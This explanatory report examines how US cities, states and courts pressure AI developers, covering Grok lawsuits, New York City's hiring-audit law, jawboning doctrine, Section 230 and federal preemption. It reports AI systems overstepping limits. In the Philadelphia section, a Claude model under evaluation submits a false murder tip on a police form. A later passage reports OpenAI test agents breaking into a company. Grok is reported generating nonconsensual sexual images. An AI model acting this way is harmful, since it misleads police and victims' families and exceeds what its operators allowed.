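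He has since pressured the companies that help such businesses find customers. In July 2026 he sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five. The apps were advertised mainly as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that they could make fake nudes. In the letters, he accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales by hosting the apps and taking a share of the payments, TechSpot reported.

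In September, Chiu also questioned Meta in *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). He cited a watchdog group that had found 332 ads on Facebook and Instagram containing apparent AI-generated abuse images. Of these, 298 led to AI image or video apps. The group had reported 129 active ads to Meta, which replied that 73 of them broke none of its rules. Chiu gave Meta 28 days to explain how the ads had passed its review.

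Apple, Google and Meta have headquarters in California, so they can't disappear the way a website owner in another country can. But these letters concern what the companies sell or advertise, not the models they train.

### Baltimore sues Grok's developer

Baltimore sued the AI developer xAI on March 24, 2026, along with X Corp and SpaceX, which had announced in February that it was acquiring xAI. Technical.ly described Baltimore as the first municipality to challenge Grok. California had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two months earlier.

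In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), Baltimore sued under its own consumer-protection ordinance, which the city council passed in 2023, according to The Baltimore Banner. The city argues that X and xAI deceived residents because X's rules banned sexual images made without consent and xAI's banned sexual depictions of real people, yet Grok produced both. According to the complaint, xAI responded to the outcry by limiting image tools on X to paying users, but its separate app still offered much the same features.

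The city also makes an unfairness claim, which may be the better one. A stranger can use Grok to undress a woman in a photo even if she has never opened it, and she has no way to avoid that. A deception claim fits her case badly because she may never have read xAI's promises.

The complaint is weaker on how much of this happened in Baltimore. It cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, but that figure covers the whole platform. To get a local number, the lawyers assume that Baltimore residents use X at the national rate and arrive at 175,000 to 180,000 accounts, though their inputs give about 173,000. Either number is only a guess at how many people could have seen the images.

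Baltimore wants the maximum penalty for each violation and an order to change Grok's design. Such an order could affect users well outside the city. xAI could try to block the feature only in Baltimore, but locating users that precisely is unreliable, so it might find it simpler to change Grok for everyone.

Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better under state consumer laws than under purely local ones. Baltimore's ordinance is three years old, so judges have few earlier decisions to follow. This is less of a problem because the ordinance borrows its definitions from Maryland's consumer law, which courts have interpreted for decades.

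SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Insurance Journal, 2026). Baltimore's suit against Musk had moved to federal court by late May (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the city's claims by early December.

### Why did New York City's hiring law produce so few audits?

A city can pass an ordinance to set a rule before anyone is hurt. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing an ordinance on software that scores or ranks job applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law requiring companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

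New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.7. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool.

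For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used hiring software and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has violated the law or is exempt from it, which is the problem the title refers to.

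The city made it easy for employers to be exempt. Its rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. For example, the law applies if an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 35% on an interview and 25% on a written test. If the employer raises the interview to 45% and cuts the test to 15%, the law no longer applies, even though the software still counts for 40%. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and they don't have to publish that decision or send it to the city.

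Complaints can't make up for this. A rejected applicant can complain about being scored by software only if she knows it happened, and she would normally learn that from the notice. An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt won't send one, so the worst violations are the least likely to generate complaints.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their results, because a ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so if the city finds out, a year of violations could cost an employer more than $500,000.

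The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, was not good at detecting noncompliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective" and criticized its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about who is exempt, so some of the 17 may not be violations, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

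The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections will help, but the city would gain more by requiring every large employer to file a short statement on whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to file would then be a violation that anyone could see.

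The law puts its duties on employers, not on the companies that build the software. A vendor may arrange an audit to reassure its customers, but the employer remains responsible. Vendors therefore have some commercial reason to test for bias, if their customers believe the city will enforce the law.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

Cities also have to deal with AI systems they never chose to use. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled out the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

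CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable" and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time. A more convincing tip could have led them to question an innocent person or given a family false hope. Anthropic could have avoided the risk with little effort by testing the model on copies of web pages, or by letting it fill out forms but not submit them.

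On October 9, Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents and said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was a larger change than many official letters have led to, but nothing suggests that the police, who had known about the tip for only two days, had asked for it. Anthropic was also dealing with similar incidents on other government websites.

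Philadelphia had poor legal options. Laws against false police reports generally require the person to know that the report is false, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about this one when Claude sent it. The city could sue over wasted police time, but it could claim little. The main thing its police could do was embarrass the company, as the five secretaries of state tried to do over Grok's ballot deadlines.

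A city has more control over the AI it buys. It can refuse to buy a system unless the vendor shares test results or promises to report incidents promptly, and a large enough customer might get a developer to agree. To do this, the city has to know what AI its departments are using. In New York City, the state comptroller found in 2026 that some risk assessments were still voluntary and that officials relied on agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations.

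### How much do states let cities regulate?

Cities get their powers from the state, and the legislature can usually remove their authority over a subject. California and Texas have both done this with AI, though California removed much less.

California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, can't pass its own ordinance on how the company must contain a dangerous model. The city could still regulate hiring software, as New York City does, unless another state law prevented it. The clause also doesn't affect Chiu's lawsuits, because he enforces a state statute rather than a local rule.

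The Texas AI act overrides local rules on the use of AI systems generally. If Austin copied New York City's hiring law, the copy would almost certainly be invalid, even though the state act has no audit requirement of its own.

California's approach is easier to defend than Texas's. The United States has more than 19,000 municipal governments, and a developer can't sensibly train a different model for each. Few of them employ anyone who could judge whether a frontier model is safe. An Austin rule on the use of AI in hiring would affect only employers there and wouldn't require developers to change their models, but Texas has barred local rules like this too.

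Because of these limits, cities and counties must rely mainly on lawsuits to put pressure on developers. Lawsuits work best when the developer also sells its product to the public. xAI trains Grok, runs it and advertises it to people in Baltimore, so the city can challenge both the company's promises and Grok's design. The makers of the open-source models behind the nudify sites in San Francisco's case may have had no dealings with the sites' users, which makes a consumer case against them much harder.

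## What legal limits do courts place on this pressure?

Officials may criticize a company, ask it to change its product and enforce ordinary law against it, but they may not threaten it to suppress lawful speech. Most of the pressure on AI companies so far is probably lawful. The clearest exception is Missouri's 2025 demand that four companies explain their chatbots' unfavorable answers about Donald Trump. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, or whether Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms hosting other people's content, covers text that a company's own model generates.

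### When does a request become a threat?

Lawyers use the term "jawboning" for an official pressing a private company to do something the official has not ordered and may have no power to order. The Supreme Court set the basic limit in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on youth morality had sent a book distributor lists of titles it thought unfit for minors. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded the distributor that it recommended prosecutions to the attorney general, and it gave the police its lists. An officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Court called this censorship, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

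*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with more direct power. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised New York's insurers, had offered to overlook violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, even though some of the NRA's insurance programs were illegal. An attorney general with a valid case against an AI company can therefore still break the law by using that case to suppress speech.

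Judges ask whether a reasonable person who knew the whole context would take the official's words as a threat. They usually consider four factors, none of which decides the case alone: the wording, the official's power over the recipient, any mention of consequences, and how the recipient understood the message.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, makes it hard for anyone except the company to bring such cases. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they could not sue because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused any particular removal. A ChatGPT user who suspected that a state's letter had made its answers more cautious would face the same problem. OpenAI could sue more easily, but it has to deal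 with the same officials for years and may find it simpler to give in.

### Two letters compared

In July 2025, Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey's office wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative media-watch group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last. He asked for all documents on the training data, weighting or design behind the ranking, and expected an answer within about 30 days.

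The five election officials who wrote to X about Grok's false ballot deadlines took a much milder approach.

| What judges consider | Election officials to X, 2024 | Missouri to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Calling on" and "urge" | Asks for "voluntary compliance", though the office announced a "formal demand letter" |
| Power over the company | Almost none | Can subpoena and sue under the state's consumer-protection law |
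| Consequences mentioned | None | A possible breach of that law, and loss of a federal "safe harbor" |
| How the company took it | X linked to a different website from the one they wanted | Unclear |

A secretary of state's lack of power is not a complete defense, since the Rhode Island commission had none either. But the commission threatened to involve someone who had power, while the Minnesota Secretary of State and the other signers did not mention a prosecutor. X also felt free to choose its own solution. Its lawyers could still have argued that officials should not correct a private company's speech, but that argument is weak when officials only make a request in a letter, because they are allowed to speak too.

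The subject of each letter matters as much as its tone. The secretaries wanted the correct ballot deadline, whichever party it helped, and anyone can check that date against state law. Bailey objected to answers about which president was worst on antisemitism, which no official record shows. He called the answers contrary to "objective historical facts", citing the embassy's move to Jerusalem and Trump's Jewish relatives. Those facts are relevant, but people who accept all of them could still rank the presidents differently.

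Bailey's best defense is that he was asking about advertising. If Microsoft sold Copilot as neutral while secretly training it to disfavor one politician, it might have deceived customers, and an attorney general can ask about that. But he undercut this defense in the Missouri Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, by promising to "aggressively push back against this new wave of censorship targeted at our President". A judge could reasonably conclude that he wanted a different answer about Trump, and a company could satisfy him by supplying one.

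The announcement also says that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last, but leaves out Copilot. If exactly three chatbots ranked him last, as Bailey told Microsoft, one of the two lists is wrong. An office that suspects deception should at least establish what answer the product gave before demanding internal records.

In his hint about the safe harbor, Bailey described it as immunity for "neutral publishers", but Section 230 does not require neutrality. A company's lawyers would know this, but they would still learn from the hint that the state was looking for ways to hurt the company.

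Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that Bailey was in effect complaining that the companies did not censor their models enough. His office had also led the *Murthy* lawsuit, and in the letter he still objected to federal officials "browbeating" social media companies. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the free-speech group FIRE, treats his letter to OpenAI as a threat to investigate the company over its chatbot's opinions. None of the four companies appears to have sued, and Bailey has since left office, so no judge has ruled on the letters.

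The December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general is harder to judge. The signatories had real power, cited laws and set a deadline, much as Bailey did. But most of their demands concerned dangers to children and vulnerable users, not opinions, and officials may warn a company that it seems to be breaking a valid law. An attorney general who used the letter's broad definition of "delusional" output to attack a chatbot's political answers, however, would be in much the same position as Bailey.

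### When is an investigation retaliation?

A subpoena can violate the First Amendment before anyone enforces it. In November 2023, the watchdog group Media Matters reported that X was showing companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts. Four days later X sued the group, and Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened a consumer-protection investigation the same day. He soon demanded the group's records on its funding, reporting and communications with advertisers.

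A federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the demand in May 2025. Judge Edwards (2025), in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*, explained that officials may not punish people for protected speech, and that an investigation can be a punishment. In such a case, the recipient has to show three things:

- It engaged in protected speech.
- The official's action would deter a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking.
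- The official acted because of the speech.

Motive is usually the hardest to prove, but Paxton had supplied evidence himself. His press release called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization", and he urged other attorneys general to investigate it. He also did not dispute that the investigation was retaliatory, so the case may be less useful against an official who hides his motive and denies retaliating. Paxton had previously argued the opposite. Edwards noted that when Massachusetts investigated Exxon, Texas told a court that using such a demand to silence a company "harms everyone".

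A chatbot maker would have more trouble than Media Matters, a news organization, with the first step, which is showing that the speech at issue is protected. OpenAI's public statements about AI policy are plainly protected, so a state could not subpoena the company to punish it for them. But if a state subpoenas OpenAI because of what ChatGPT wrote, OpenAI first has to persuade a judge that ChatGPT's answers deserve the same protection.

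### How far does the Supreme Court's subpoena ruling go?

On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, a case about when the recipient of a state subpoena can go to federal court. First Choice runs pregnancy centers in New Jersey that oppose abortion. The state suspected it of misleading clients and donors, and subpoenaed documents that included donors' identities. Lower federal courts ruled that First Choice had sued too early, because no state judge had yet ordered it to hand anything over.

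According to Oyez's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*, which uses the case's earlier name, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a demand for donor records causes harm as soon as an official makes it, because people become less willing to give. New Jersey's promises to limit the request or keep the names confidential did not remove that harm.

The ruling rejected a rule that had protected state officials in some courts. In 2016, another appeals court refused to hear Google's challenge to a subpoena from Mississippi's attorney general because a state court had not yet enforced it. That is no longer enough by itself to refuse a challenge. But the justices discussed only the right of association, according to an analysis in Law360 (2026), and left open whether a threatened enforcement suit is enough to let other subpoena recipients sue.

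Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AG's Subpoena Power Over Donor Information* suggests that businesses could use the decision against any subpoena that burdens a constitutional right. Missouri's request for records about the Trump ranking would be a good candidate for such a challenge if it came as a subpoena, since a company might soften its model's political answers to avoid explaining them. Alabama's subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in would be a poor candidate, because hacking a company is not speech and most of the requests concern test logs and safety policies. OpenAI could object to the request for the names of employees who raised concerns, which is the one most like a demand for a donor list, but the objection would look odd because the company has just dismissed three safety researchers.

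Winning the right to sue in federal court may not help a company if a state court decides first. In a case described in the Law360 analysis, the anti-immigration group VDARE challenged a New York subpoena in federal court. The state then sued in its own court to enforce the subpoena and won a final judgment, which also ended the federal case. States often have faster procedures for enforcing subpoenas, so they can get a ruling first even when the company sues first. A federal judge may also decline to interfere once the state has begun a proceeding that resembles a prosecution.

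The First Choice dispute is still unresolved. In June, First Choice asked a federal judge to block the subpoena, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026).

Attorneys general reasonably argue that they must ask questions before they can know whether a company broke the law. If every subpoena led to a federal lawsuit, the richest companies could delay investigations for years. Companies reply that a subpoena is costly and embarrassing even if the state never proves anything, so they need a judge to review it before the damage occurs. Both concerns are valid, and a sensible compromise is to let companies into federal court early when they can identify specific speech that the demand discourages, and leave ordinary objections about cost and breadth to state judges.

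### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In the best-known case on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, the judge left the question open. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

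Conway's wording allowed her to change her mind once she had more evidence. The Free Speech Center reports that she also let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. That is a little awkward, since people normally have a right to receive something only if it is speech.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman (2025) calls Conway's doubt that chatbot output is speech plainly wrong, because strings of words are speech by definition. He thinks the real question is who is speaking. He argues that the companies weakened their defense by stressing their listeners' rights instead of their own. They had a motive to do so, because a company that claims a chatbot's words as its own is easier to sue for defamation.

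Officials can answer that constitutional protection for speech depends on a person deciding what to say, and nobody at Character Technologies chose the words that Garcia's son read. The companies can reply that people chose the training data, the instructions and the character's personality. They also have a strong argument that without protection, a government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders, an example from Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The Missouri letters show that this worry is realistic. If a chatbot's answers were not speech, *Bantam Books* would give Microsoft little protection against an attorney general who wanted a better ranking for Trump.

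Courts can protect an AI system's output and still allow many lawsuits against its developer. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory because an app's design is part of its maker's expression and nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app says.

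Goldman is right about some features but not all. A judge can decide whether an app should have asked for a user's age without reading a single conversation. He also argued that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography websites. Flattery is a harder case. A state can say it objects to a chatbot endorsing whatever the user believes, regardless of the opinion. But flattery consists entirely of words, and a company could call a warm tone an editorial choice.

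Companies that want constitutional protection for a product's design may have to prove that the design expresses something. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to block the state's restrictions on addictive social media feeds because the trade group NetChoice had not shown how they burdened its members' expression. *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state in the case, notes that the Supreme Court has left open which algorithmic feeds count as expression. A chatbot maker should find it easier to prove expression, because a chatbot writes sentences while a feed only ranks posts.

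The companies in Garcia's case settled early in 2026, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, so the case will not produce an appeals court ruling. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI or the private suits over the Florida State University shooting could produce one.

Other courts have also decided chatbot cases without settling the larger questions. In July 2026, a judge left several of them open in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says the chatbot told him so. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence. Internal records would be much better, which is the best argument for Bailey's request for documents.

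Disclaimers can also weaken a state's claim that a chatbot's statements deceived consumers. In 2025 OpenAI defeated a defamation suit in Georgia partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would take its output as fact, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. This defense doesn't apply to claims about the company's own promises, such as California's against OpenAI. The Constitution also doesn't protect false advertising, so these claims should survive whatever courts decide about ChatGPT's answers.

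### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that websites would not be liable for everything their users post. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect anyone who helped create or develop the content.

A chatbot maker can argue that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote, in response to a user's question. This argument is most persuasive when the model quotes a web page. When xAI's Grok listed nine states whose ballot deadlines had supposedly passed, no user had supplied the list, and officials can say that Grok composed it. The argument also fits poorly with the free-speech argument, because a company that claims a chatbot's answers as its own expression can hardly say that somebody else provided them.

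Early rulings tend to favor the officials' view. In March 2026, a California federal court indicated in *Bouck v. Meta* that Section 230 might not protect Meta from liability for advertising content that its own AI tools produced. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who analyzed the decision, caution that its importance depends on whether other courts follow it.

Accounts of the Garcia case differ on whether the court ruled on Section 230 immunity. Best Law Firms reports that Conway rejected the companies' claim to it, while Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that the court did not address Section 230. The second account is more likely correct, since Goldman's detailed review of the ruling does not describe a Section 230 defense.

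The law still strongly protects companies that host AI content made by others. California passed two laws against election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates, and AB 2839 restricted people from distributing it. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against both in August 2025. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Mendez struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds in a case brought by the satirical site the Babylon Bee and others.

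California's AB 2655 had a serious purpose, because a convincing fake released the night before an election can spread faster than any correction. But according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, the law covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. A platform worried about lawsuits would probably remove satire as well.

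The case over AB 2655 moved to the Ninth Circuit. In a brief for the video platform Rumble, Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) argued that the law also violates the First Amendment by discriminating by viewpoint and compelling speech. This matters for AI developers because, if the court accepted the argument, a state could not revive the law simply by applying it to companies outside Section 230. It is unclear whether the Ninth Circuit has ruled, or whether California appealed the decision on AB 2839.

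X hosts someone else's content when a user uploads a fake video of a candidate, but xAI helps create the video when Grok generates it. A state therefore has a better chance of regulating the tool that generates the video than the platform where it spreads, as long as the state's law also satisfies the First Amendment.

Even a company with a good Section 230 defense may have to wait to use it on appeal. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it immunity. In the western states, a company that loses this argument at the start will usually have to hand over evidence, and perhaps go through a trial, before it can appeal, which gives it a strong reason to settle.

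### Can a state court reach a developer somewhere else?

Any company can be sued where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, which for OpenAI means Delaware and California. A court in another state has power over a company only if the company deliberately did something connected to that state and the lawsuit relates to what it did. Courts usually ask whether the defendant "should reasonably anticipate being haled into court there", as Edwards put it in the Media Matters case.

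A state's courts can usually hear a suit against an out-of-state developer that sells its chatbot nationwide. In *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana's courts hear a suit over a crash there because Ford advertised and sold the same model in Montana, even though it had first sold that particular car in another state. OpenAI likewise sells subscriptions in Florida, so the state has a strong basis for suing in its own courts over what ChatGPT told Floridians.

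A developer can object that it offers the same website everywhere and did not single out any state. The Ninth Circuit weakened that objection in 2025, when it let a California shopper sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over the collection of his data. The court held that a company can aim its conduct at a state even if it treats all states the same way.

Developers have a better objection to a state court's jurisdiction when the events at issue happened outside the state. OpenAI ran its July hacking test outside Alabama, and its agents broke into a company based elsewhere. Selling ChatGPT in Alabama does not automatically let the state's courts hear a claim about that test. Alabama would do better to claim that OpenAI's safety promises misled Alabama customers, because that claim relates directly to OpenAI's business in the state.

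The same rule can work against officials. Paxton had to defend his demand in Washington, D.C., because he had sent it there by FedEx and hired a process server to deliver it. Edwards also cited a decision that let Texas courts hear a case against New Jersey's attorney general over a cease-and-desist letter to a Texas business. An attorney general who threatens a California developer over its speech may therefore have to defend the threat in a California court.

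### What if one state's demand changes the product for everyone?

The Constitution limits how far a state may burden commerce between states, but the limit is weaker than companies would like. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very tight confinement. Californians buy about 13% of the nation's pork, nearly all of it from outside the state, so the law mainly affects farms elsewhere. When pork producers challenged the law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people do business in other states. Courts mainly look at whether a state favors its own businesses over those from other states.

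The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits. They lost that claim by only five votes to four, and the justices in the majority disagreed about why, so an AI company could still make the same argument.

California's SB 53 should be fairly safe under this ruling because it applies equally to developers inside and outside the state. So should a state's consumer-protection suit over a chatbot that people there use. Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models is more doubtful. California regulated pork that sellers brought into California, while Florida wants to halt work done in another state on models that no Floridian can use yet. Florida can answer that OpenAI will release the models there soon and that waiting for an injury would be reckless. A judge could meet most of that concern by barring an unsafe model's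 release in Florida without stopping its development.

The interstate commerce argument has not yet helped technology companies much. NetChoice raised it against California's children's design code, but the Ninth Circuit decided the March 2026 appeal mainly on other grounds, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

AI companies can argue that they are in a worse position than the pork producers. A farmer can raise some pigs under California's rules and sell the rest in Texas, but a change that one state demands in a model's training affects users everywhere, including those in other states who cannot vote for the official who demanded it. States could also make incompatible demands, for example if one forbids a chatbot to refuse political questions and another requires it to refuse them.

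Officials can reply that a company accepts a state's rules when it chooses to sell there, and that a national product would otherwise escape every state's law. It also matters which part of the product has to change. Companies can turn on an age check, a warning or a link to a state election website by user location, though location data is imperfect. They cannot remove a tendency such as flattery in only one state if doing so requires retraining the model. Judges writing orders for one state could require local settings where those would work, and order changes to the model itself only for harms that settings cannot prevent.

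## How does federal AI policy affect what states can do?

Federal policy has so far taken little power away from the states. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law to displace state AI rules, and the Trump administration does not appear to have won a court ruling against one. The administration has sided with xAI in lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota and threatened to withhold money from states whose AI laws it considers onerous. The two main House proposals would let attorneys general keep using general consumer-protection law, their most useful tool, but would weaken or replace state laws on frontier developers.

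### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. This power comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it overrides. Section 230 contains such a clause, which allowed a judge to strike down California's law requiring platforms to block election deepfakes.

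When a federal law expressly preempts state law, its wording determines how much power states lose. In 1978, Congress barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. In 1987, the National Association of Attorneys General adopted guidelines on airfare advertising, and several attorneys general warned airlines that misleading ads broke state consumer-protection laws. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court sided with the airlines because a rule about advertising fares relates to fares. States now use the same kind of general consumer-protection law against chatbot makers. A federal AI law with similarly broad wording could stop them from doing so, even if it didn't mention consumer protection.

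Courts can also find that federal law overrides state law when Congress didn't say so, which is called implied preemption. This can happen when a company can't obey both laws, when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit that blamed Honda for leaving out an airbag, because a federal rule had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints and the suit would have taken away that choice. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue a drug maker over a warning that federal regulators had approved, because the company could have strengthened the warning on its own.

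Implied preemption is a weak argument against state AI laws for now, because it requires a conflict with federal law, and Congress has passed no general law on how developers must test or release models.

An executive order can't override state law by itself. The president can only tell federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has given them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts follow an international court's judgment about a death-row prisoner. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* applies the same principle to President Trump's order on state AI laws, explaining that those laws stay in force until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

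### From a failed moratorium to an executive order

Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI in 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill. It would have broadly barred states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senators negotiated a five-year version, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

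The vote understates support for the moratorium. Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the five-year compromise collapsed.

Ordinary consumer-protection suits might have survived the House's moratorium, which exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable products. But a company could have argued in every case that the state was treating its chatbot differently, and it is unclear what product is comparable to ChatGPT.

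Trump tried another route on December 11, 2025, with an executive order printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave several agencies work to do:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money.
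- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states that would not agree to stop enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

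Only the last two steps are aimed directly at preempting state law, and the legal basis for both is weak. An agency's rule can override state law only where Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The FCC regulates communications, and Congress has not clearly given it power over AI models. An FTC policy statement only explains how the agency reads the law, and a judge may read it differently.

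The theory about truthful outputs is also doubtful. Suppose a bank's model predicts that applicants from one neighborhood are more likely to default, and a state makes the bank change the model because it disadvantages a racial group. The administration could call the new predictions false. The state could reply that the old and new predictions are both estimates about people who haven't borrowed yet, so neither is "the truth". The theory would be even harder to use against an attorney general's deception suit, which tries to make a company's statements more accurate.

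Withholding money could work faster, because legislators may change a law to protect a grant before a judge decides whether the threat is legal. States could argue that Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants. The broadband penalty also depends on the Commerce Department's list, and the FCC's deadline doesn't start running until that list exists. The list was due by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has published it.

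Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave in place lawful state rules on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the task force can still challenge a state's child-safety law.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, with members from offices including the Solicitor General's and the Civil Division. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) repeats the grounds that Trump's order gives for challenging state laws: interference with interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, and anything else that makes a state law illegal. The task force's target is "State AI laws". A consumer-protection statute passed decades before chatbots existed doesn't fit that description, so the task force has no obvious mandate to oppose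 a case such as California's against OpenAI.

### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's 2024 AI act was the only state law that Trump singled out in the order. On April 9, 2026, before the act took effect, xAI sued to block it, and the federal government moved to join the case on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes that motion as the administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power over AI.

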